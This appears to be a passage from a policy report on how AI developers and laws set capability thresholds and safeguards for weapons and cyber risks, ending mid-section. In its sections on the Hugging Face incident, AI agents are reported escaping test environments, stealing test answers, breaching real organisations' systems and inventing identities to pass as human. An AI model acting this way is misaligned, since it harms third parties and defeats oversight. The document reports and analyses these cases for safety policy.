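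Tests of ability have a different weakness. They can become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer show differences between them. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, but its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit. Anthropic has had the same problem with an unreleased model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company is less confident in its risk assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements.

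A low score can be just as misleading if the testers did not draw out everything the model could do. For example, GPT-4 could already reason in steps when OpenAI released it in 2023, but the company only later developed the training that made full use of this ability. Even an accurate test of GPT-4 at the time would have given little indication of how far the ability could be developed.

METR based its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on stated assumptions, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. An outside tester can't easily check either. Help Net Security reports that AISI warned that better tools, a larger budget or a human helper might improve on the results in its simulated network. A finding that a model can't do something is therefore provisional, especially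 for an open-weight model, which other people can keep improving after its developer stops testing.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its experimental AI agents had gone outside a cybersecurity test. One ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on an unnamed model that OpenAI has since taken offline. The Indian Express reported that they exploited weaknesses in the test environment, then obtained the test's answers from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. To find out how capable the models were, OpenAI had given them broader abilities than usual.

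OpenAI expected the models to attack something, but not this target. The models pursued the test's goal by a route its designers had not intended, and so affected a real company. Kaplan and Garrick's advice to reserve some probability for scenarios that no one has thought of applies well here, because a list of failures to test for would probably not have included cheating on the test by breaking into another company.

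After the incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three similar cases, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It blamed misconfigured test environments. The rate was about 1 in 47,000 runs. If such cases were spread evenly, a set of 3,000 runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of containing one.

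The rate was far higher at AISI, where Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of one test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pass as a human. Britain's AI minister told The Indian Express that the actions failed and that AISI stopped them quickly. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which again shows how much a failure rate depends on the setting.

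The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better when it believes it is being tested. In this case, the belief that nothing was real went along with worse behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. This does not mean the model would be safe in real use, because it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count such behaviour as a failure even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

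At a nuclear or biological facility, an AI system's mistaken belief about what is real can be dangerous in itself. A system that mistook a real alarm for an exercise could do as much harm as one that mistook an exercise for an attack.

### Can staged release and monitoring replace prediction?

Developers can answer that they don't need to predict everything, because they can release a model to a few users, watch what happens, fix what goes wrong and then widen access. Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Mythos* how Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, giving it at first only to cybersecurity firms so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. AISI took a similar approach after its own incident. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most of its testing about two months later.

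Releasing a model in stages and fixing faults as they appear works well for most harms. Suppose a fault affects one user in 100,000. A first stage with 1,000 users has only about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. When the company opens the model to a million users, it should expect about ten cases. If the fault produces a wrong invoice, the company can fix it after the first complaint and compensate the customer. If the fault gives someone real help with a contagious weapon, the first case may be a catastrophe that happens before the company can fix anything.

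The delay before harm appears makes this worse. A wrong invoice comes to light within days, but someone who got useful advice on a weapon could spend months on laboratory work before causing any harm. By then the company might have passed through several further stages, each time taking the absence of reported harm as evidence of safety. If the model was open-weight, the company could not withdraw the files.

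Early users are also the wrong sample for predicting misuse, because the company picks people it trusts. Their use can reveal a good deal about what the model can do and how it tends to behave, but almost nothing about what a hostile user would attempt.

Monitoring can shorten the delay if it catches the attempt instead of the result. A monitor, often another AI model, reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and can block a step before the agent takes it. This is probably the best substitute for prediction that developers have, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are declining, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated. A monitor on a company's servers also cannot observe what a user does in a laboratory.

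Deploying an AI system in stages works better when the early stages exclude anything that could cause irreversible harm. A hospital might let an AI suggest doses for a year before letting it set them, and a developer can release a model with its advanced biology capabilities blocked. But a year without incidents is evidence only about the restricted version, so the developer has to rely on prediction again when it removes the block.

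## How do company policies and laws tie safeguards to severity?

Leading AI companies publish policies that set out capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them. Anthropic wrote the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. European and Californian law now require the largest developers to have such a policy, and New York's will from January 2027. None of these laws specifies how strong the safeguards must be, so the companies' own wording still matters a great deal.

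### From a feared outcome to a safeguard

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out the method most explicitly. Meta starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, such as the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. It then describes how this could happen and lists the abilities a model would need to help, such as doctoral-level knowledge of the relevant field. Staff test the model for those abilities before they add safeguards. If the model could "substantially contribute" to the outcome, Meta may release it only once safeguards have reduced the risk to that of a model that could not.

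Severity mainly determines which outcomes Meta puts on its list. A listed outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, and impossible to achieve at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI. Its effects must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta's other safety processes cover harms that build up slowly or that people can partly repair. The requirement is the same for every listed outcome, whether it would kill thousands of people or millions. An engineer choosing a safety integrity level would require a more reliable barrier against the outcome that would kill millions.

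Google distinguishes a little more finely between levels of harm. A model that could lead to "significant but not severe" harm needs an assessment of the residual risk before release. One that could add expected harm on a severe scale also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The table compares the four companies' thresholds for weapons.

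| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Substitutes for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | The same minimum protections at both, covering more uses at the upper |
| OpenAI | "High": gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without a human | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
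| Google | Helps people with low to medium resources, adding expected harm on a severe scale | None for weapons | A safety case and a recommended level of security |
| Meta | Helps less skilled people to use known medium-impact weapons | Helps highly skilled groups to make high-impact or new ones | Safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" |

xAI, now part of SpaceX, took a different approach in the August 2025 version of its Risk Management Framework. It set a target for the safeguard instead of describing a dangerous ability: its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those about biological and chemical weapons. An outsider could check that much more easily than the thresholds in the table. But at a rate of 1 in 20, someone who sends 14 independent requests has slightly better than even odds of getting at least one answer. The target also stays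 the same as the model becomes more capable, and an answer from a stronger model could do far more harm.

The most developed framework in China comes from the consultancy Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds its own models. Published in July 2025, it sets "yellow lines" as early warnings that call for tighter controls, and "red lines" beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, whose models are better known, had published nothing comparable when the Future of Life Institute reviewed them in late 2025.

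### What counts as help?

The companies measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's upper threshold uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

Suppose 2 percent of a group could complete a dangerous project with 2021 tools, 8 percent could with the AI models competitors already sell, and 10 percent could with a new model. The new model adds eight percentage points over the 2021 tools but only two over competitors' models. If each company compared its model only with competitors' models, the share could climb to 50 percent in small steps without anyone recording a large uplift. Companies that kept comparing new models with the 2021 tools would record the full increase.

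Google may still take other companies' models into account later, when it decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. Its framework notes that a release is less likely to increase risk materially if another public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. Anthropic allows a similar argument. If that argument is a major reason for going ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve. Even if this reasoning is correct for each release, it can let the least careful company set the standard for everyone.

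The thresholds are also vague about how many people a model must help. AI Lab Watch points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Out of a million novices, 0.01 percent would be 100 people.

### How much stricter do the safeguards become?

Anthropic firmly promises only slightly more at its upper threshold than at its lower one, even though the upper threshold is for weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19. At the lower threshold, the company will maintain its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which include classifiers, trusted access for vetted users, continual attempts to defeat its own safeguards, and security against theft of the model. At the upper threshold, it will apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the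 most worrying threats.

Alongside these promises, Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry. Under this standard, a developer would need to make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get around the safeguards or use a stolen model to cause catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security at about level 4 on RAND's five-level scale. Williams and Freund describe level 4 as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this standard on its own.

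OpenAI requires safeguards earlier for more dangerous capabilities. At the High level, it requires sufficient safeguards before deployment. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This matters because a thief can steal an unreleased model, and an AI agent can cause harm during testing, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

Google recommends only moderately strong security for a model at its main weapons level. It reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a more capable thief could publish the model's files for anyone to use, and Google warns that a leak could be highly damaging.

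At Meta's "high" risk level, the company promises to tighten access to the model to prevent theft. But at the more dangerous "critical" level, it makes the same promise only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta does add a stronger condition at the critical level, allowing development to continue only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels.

### What if nobody can rule the ability out?

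Tests rarely show clearly that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore sometimes treated a model as dangerous because they couldn't rule it out, which is called precautionary activation. Anthropic did this in May 2025 by applying ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI describes the same approach in its legal framework, and adds that a single round of tests gives a lower bound on what a model may later do in real use.

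The case for precaution is that safeguards can cost much less than the harm they might prevent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that safeguards would prevent $10 billion of expected harm if it has. The safeguards are then worth up to $1 billion, even though the model is probably below the threshold. More severe harm justifies acting on a smaller chance. None of the companies states what chance is small enough to ignore, and no test can reduce it to zero, so deciding when they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold remains a matter of judgement.

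The clearest recent case involved cyberattacks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including during training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave more detail on 18 August about securing OpenAI's research systems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company also paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold.

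On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have worked on Astra under weaker security for more than three weeks. The case also shows that a threshold can make a company stop some of its work while competitors carry on, at least for a few weeks.

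Companies have been less willing to apply the "cannot rule out" rule to the upper threshold for weapons. Under a strict version of that rule, Anthropic's unclear result for Claude Mythos 5 in June would have counted as crossing that threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy, in effect from October 2024, came closer to such a rule by requiring the company to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from its thresholds. The current policy calls for a weaker test, in which Anthropic discusses whether it believes it has crossed them. Even so, the company restricted access to advanced biology in Mythos 5.

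Google tries to avoid the problem with "alert thresholds", warning levels set below the main one and meant to flag a model that might reach the main level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google looks at it more closely and makes a response plan. But if Google judges that the model is still far from the main level, the response may simply be to move the alert threshold.

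### From safety levels to arguments

Anthropic's first policy borrowed its format from biosafety levels and worked in a similar way. Each AI Safety Level had a list of required protections, and the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic loosened this structure in stages. In October 2024 it stopped fixing its tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models for the level below. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that an unguarded model was more likely to reach large numbers of people because someone bypassed its safeguards than because someone stole it.

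Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic considers fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models, because nobody can yet tell which protections they will need. It instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained and lets the developer choose the evidence. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report covering its public models and some internal ones.

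Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains such an argument. Its case on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has thought of the important ways things could go wrong. A reader can dispute each claim separately, which is harder with a statement that a model is at level 3. But people can disagree indefinitely about whether an argument is strong enough, whereas it is obvious when a control on a fixed list is missing.

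The roadmap gives outsiders something more definite to check. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build an internal method that found ways past the company's chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and reported meeting the goal in October 2026. But the company both set the goal and judged the result, and it can revise its other goals.

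### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Anthropic's main reason is competition. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

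Williams and Freund report a second reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, because doing so would trigger very costly protections or even a pause. Such a declaration now requires less of the company, which may make it more willing to admit that a model is dangerous but also weakens the response to that admission.

Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its protections if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think an honest statement of its limits is better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They still see a drawback to dropping the promise, because breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while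 a report that admits high risk and defends the release anyway would probably attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model until it can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained that risk. These promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. Neither promise would cover a model that crossed the upper threshold for weapons but not the one for research. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

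### Do thresholds move as models approach them?

Until 26 May 2026, Anthropic's upper threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers develop new weapons. Version 3.3 changed the threshold to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic (2026) explains in its changelog that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

There is a reasonable case for the new wording. Nearly any good research assistant significantly helps a biologist, so the old threshold might have covered models that made little difference to what a weapons team could achieve. The new text is also more specific, describing a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates and putting the number of scarce experts at perhaps a few hundred.

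The timing supports the critics, who say companies move thresholds as their models approach them. The following month, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, a finding that would have come close to meeting the old wording.

Anthropic isn't the only company to revise its policy at an awkward moment. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds first outlined in 2023, Free Press Journal reported. A company learns most about a threshold when a model gets near it, so some revisions at that point are probably improvements. The company could make its revisions easier to trust by reporting, for a year or so, whether each new model crosses the old threshold as well as the new one. At present, companies decide both where the thresholds should be and who is allowed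 to move them.

### What do the laws require?

The European Union, California and New York all build on the companies' approach. The table shows how the main rules stood in December 2026.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
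| Harm covered | Large-scale harm to health, safety or society, with no set death toll | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident | As in California |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report to regulators on models and serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, and report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours |
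| Who enforces it | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU rules come closest to matching safeguards to severity. Under the AI Act, measures in the Code of Practice should be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. The code applies this to the amount of scrutiny and documentation as well as to the safeguards. Developers that sign must always assess CBRN risk, define risk levels by what a model can do, and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. But the Act's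 legal duties also apply to developers that don't sign, who must show by other means that they comply.

Under the code, developers still propose their own definition of acceptable risk, but the Commission can challenge it. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for a single violation in California.

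California's law mainly requires disclosure. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must explain how they define dangerous abilities and what they do about them, but the law does not set the thresholds or require any particular safeguard. For weapons, it covers expert-level help in making or releasing them and excludes information already publicly available in a similar form. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from the models they use internally, and they may not punish staff who report serious dangers.

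The cutoff of 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's law determines only whether the law covers a risk, so an attack that killed 51 people and a pandemic that killed millions would trigger the same duties. Lawmakers left it to companies to treat the pandemic more strictly, and Anthropic does so by reserving the term "catastrophic risk" in its policy for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence.

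SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's published framework, so the framework's exact wording matters. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and described the relevant passage as ambiguous. Under a law like this, companies that make precise promises face more risk than those that make vague ones.

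OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary ones. When OpenAI (2026) published its legal framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. Their most ambitious promises may therefore be outside the documents that California can most easily enforce.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It gives companies less time to report incidents than California's law does, and sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. Neither state requires a licence or government approval before a company releases a model.

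### Could federal law replace the state rules?

A federal law could override the rules in California and New York. Congress has so far declined to pass one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

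The argument continued into the autumn of 2026, when someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden some state rules on AI safety. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that pre-emption should be narrow and should come only with a very strong federal standard. The company also wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a federal court, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was nowhere near a very strong standard. In November, Anthropic's chief executive was still proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

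The White House has preferred voluntary agreements. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord that six companies signed on 29 September. It has four layers of control: the companies will monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent board members review the results.

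The accord doesn't specify a level of harm and can't be formally enforced, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The law firm adds that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several AI companies.

The signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to the Brazilian news site TNOnline's *EUA*. Those standards could eventually matter more than the accord, because auditors need something definite to check a company against.

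### How do independent reviewers grade the policies?

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published scores for 12 AI companies' safety frameworks, which ranged from 8 to 35 percent on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Most of the frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify which abilities would make the company pause development.

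Chemical plants and airliners have numerical limits of this kind, but the low score is partly due to a lack of evidence. A company that announced a one-in-a-million yearly chance of contributing to a biological attack could not show that it had met the target. The failure to set conditions for a pause is harder to excuse, since a company can write those down without knowing any probabilities.

The Future of Life Institute's index, also from December 2025, graded companies' safety practices more broadly. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai received Ds, and Alibaba a D−. Both sets of grades predate the current texts from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Anthropic's rewrite might gain marks for its Risk Reports and lose some for the pause.

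These reviewers worked largely from published documents, so a well-written policy could score better than it deserves. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a pilot that gives some outsiders a closer view. Staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work on OpenAI's premises to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Anthropic must commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. It must get a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Both companies still decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a weapons threshold.

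## Where should the line be drawn, and how strong must the evidence be?

The companies' thresholds describe what a model can do, but rarely how much risk would be too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI study of 12 companies' policies, scored every company below 25 percent for how clearly it defines the risk it will tolerate. Each company still accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, but outsiders can't see how much or dispute it.

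### From expected harm to a threshold

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. Testers can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. The authors recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, by deciding how much risk is acceptable, working out which ability would push the risk past that point, and then testing models for that ability. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they recommend using the estimates to inform decisions but not to determine them.

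The details of a risk threshold, such as the period it covers, can matter as much as the number. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on harm within 12 months would suit the business calendar but miss a weapons project that took several years.

To estimate the risk, Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm. For one type of attack it is

*E* = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm of a success. They calculate *E* with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences for all the types of attack they consider.

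*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate the numbers. Analysts choose a few representative scenarios, break each into steps and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick tests that indicate relevant abilities and ask experts how each number would change if a model could complete increasingly hard tasks. A computer simulation combines the experts' ranges into a range for the total harm.

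Murray and colleagues developed the procedure on cyberattacks. As a check, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in a field with many past incidents to compare against.

Their model also leaves out the possibility that more people may try an attack if it becomes more likely to work, which could matter a great deal for weapons. If AI makes success ten times as likely and that attracts twice as many attempts, expected harm rises 20-fold. An analyst who held the number of attempts fixed would miss half of that total.

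### Which stage matters most?

An attack usually has several stages, all of which must succeed. In an abstract example with four stages, the chances of success are 0.5, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Each is the chance that a stage succeeds if the earlier ones have, so the overall chance is their product, 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

| Stage | Chance of success | Overall chance if AI made this stage certain | Increase |
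|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 times |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.01 | 20 times |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10 times |
| Fourth | 0.2 | 0.0025 | 5 times |

Perfect help with the first stage only doubles the risk, while raising the second from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies it by ten. A model's score on the first stage could therefore reach 100 percent without much change in the risk. Anterola and colleagues think biology is currently somewhat like this, because AI helps most with the stages that consist mainly of information. They add that laboratory automation and biological design tools are lowering the barriers at the other stages, so this limit on the risk is temporary.

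Several modest gains can also combine into a large one. If AI doubled the chance of success at each of four stages, the overall chance would rise 16-fold.

The simple product can also understate the danger, because a stage may have more than one route through it. If an attacker can try three independent routes, each with a 0.05 chance, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.05)³ ≈ 0.14

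In the example, that would nearly triple the overall chance. It would also make defence harder, since closing one of the three routes would cut the stage's chance of success by only about a third. But this calculation assumes the attacker can try all three. Murray and colleagues use a different rule for cases where choosing one route rules out the others. In those cases, extra routes help only if one of them is better than the routes the attacker already had.

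### How widely is the model released?

How much harm a model can do depends on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier, *s*, on the harm that AI enables. They set *s* at 1 when the public can use the model through the company's servers. It is lower when the company restricts access, and it can exceed 1 for an open-weight model, because people can copy the files, retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

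A line drawn only by a model's ability would treat public access, vetted access and open weights alike, even if their expected harms differed widely. Suppose there are two attempts a year at the four-stage attack and a success would kill 100,000 people. Without AI, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If public access to a model raises the second stage's probability of success to 0.5, the toll becomes 1,000, so AI adds 900 deaths. If we multiply those added deaths by 0.05 for vetted users and by 3 for open weights, both invented figures, we get 45 and 2,700.

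Anterola and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks, using a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Their central estimate was that public access would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Effective exposure would have to fall to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to bring the harm below $1 billion, a rough reference figure they took from state law. The multipliers are their own guesses, and they counted no benefit from defenders using the same AI. Still, their estimate for public access stayed above $1 billion across the whole range of current cybercrime losses they considered, and that result is more useful than the central estimate.

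### Why is there no such figure for biology?

Anterola and colleagues could not produce a biological threshold in the same way, because none of the three quantities can be observed. For sophisticated attacks, *N* is effectively zero in the historical record, so there is no measured *P*, and *h* is the toll of an event that hasn't happened. Cybersecurity researchers can check their estimates against breach reports and simulated networks, but a panel of biology experts, however carefully it states its guesses, has no record of such attacks to check them against.

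They also looked for a test that could serve as a trigger. It had to leave room for models to improve, have support beyond a single company, and cover a whole attack. No test met all three conditions. The Virology Capabilities Test met the first two but covers only part of an attack. Anthropic's trials of written plans cover more, but outsiders can't repeat them.

They instead describe the threshold they would set if they had the data. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The threshold would apply if, for example, at least a tenth of the simulated results showed AI at least doubling the chance of success, with the gain coming from the hardest stages. This rule is cautious because it could take effect even if the most likely result was well below a doubling. The stage-by-stage estimates it needs do not yet exist.

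Waiting will not necessarily supply the missing evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that comparisons with a world without AI are becoming harder to make. As people use AI in more of their ordinary work, fewer cases show what they could do without it. Controlled trials with recruited volunteers may become the only way to make the comparison.

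### Precaution against the worst case

When nobody can estimate the probabilities, decision-makers can use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) discusses the rule for technologies including AI and repeats an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should clearly choose B.

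John Rawls, whose work inspired Gardiner's, thought the maximin rule made sense when the probabilities are unknown or very doubtful, the chooser cares little about the extra gains from the risky option, and the worst outcome is intolerable. For AI and biological weapons, the first and third conditions fit reasonably well. Whether the second fits depends on the restriction. Blocking detailed help with a known weapon deprives the public of almost nothing, so the rule supports it. Blocking advanced biology altogether could deprive people of new medicines, which they care about a great deal.

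Sunstein sees this as one of the main problems with the rule, because eliminating the worst case may also eliminate large benefits or "miracles", impose heavy costs, or create other risks that nobody can estimate. Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle* goes further, arguing that every option carries some risk, so a regulator who took precautions against all risks would forbid every step, including doing nothing. Gardiner's answer is to count only realistic threats. That helps, but judging which threats are realistic brings probability back into the decision.

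Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends special care over catastrophes, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate how large an expected loss can be. Politicians may also delay too long when the costs of a precaution come now and the benefits come much later. Both mistakes are predictable, and guarding against them doesn't require ignoring probability.

When harm can't be undone, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) suggests paying to keep the ability to act later, as an investor pays for an option. This applies to the choice between open and closed release, because a company can later open a closed model but can't recall one it has released openly. Suppose keeping a model closed for a year would cost $100 million in lost benefits, and there is a 5 percent chance that the year's testing would reveal a danger that would otherwise cause $10 billion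 in harm. The expected benefit of waiting is then $500 million, provided the company would act on what it learned.

### Can extreme cases dominate the total?

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that average harm can depend almost entirely on the most extreme outcomes if their probability falls too slowly as the harm grows. Statisticians call this a fat tail. In Weitzman's model, the expected loss from climate change had no upper limit, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis could not give a stable answer.

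If an attack killing 1,000 people has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given year, it contributes ten expected deaths. If the probability falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, attacks killing 10,000 add one expected death, those killing 100,000 add 0.1, and the total barely passes 11. But if the probability falls only fivefold, each step contributes twice as much as the one before it. The total up to a billion deaths is then 1,270 expected deaths, about half of them from the billion-death attack, which has a probability of roughly one in 1.6 million. The policy would depend largely on that probability, which nobody could measure.

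William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that Weitzman's result holds only under special assumptions. One of them implies that society would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of losing everything, but people plainly don't treat the risk from asteroids that way. Nordhaus also argued that people can learn as the danger develops and change course before the worst happens.

The first part of the reply applies well to weapons, since deaths can't exceed the world's population and the expected toll is therefore finite. The second part applies less well, because climate change unfolds over decades, whereas an engineered disease could spread in weeks. Weitzman's warning is therefore useful even without his unlimited loss. An analyst who publishes a single expected figure should show how much of it comes from the most extreme cases. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably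 underestimates risk when the tail is fat, because their ranges describe uncertainty about the average, and they advise modelling extreme cases separately.

### Counting delayed cures

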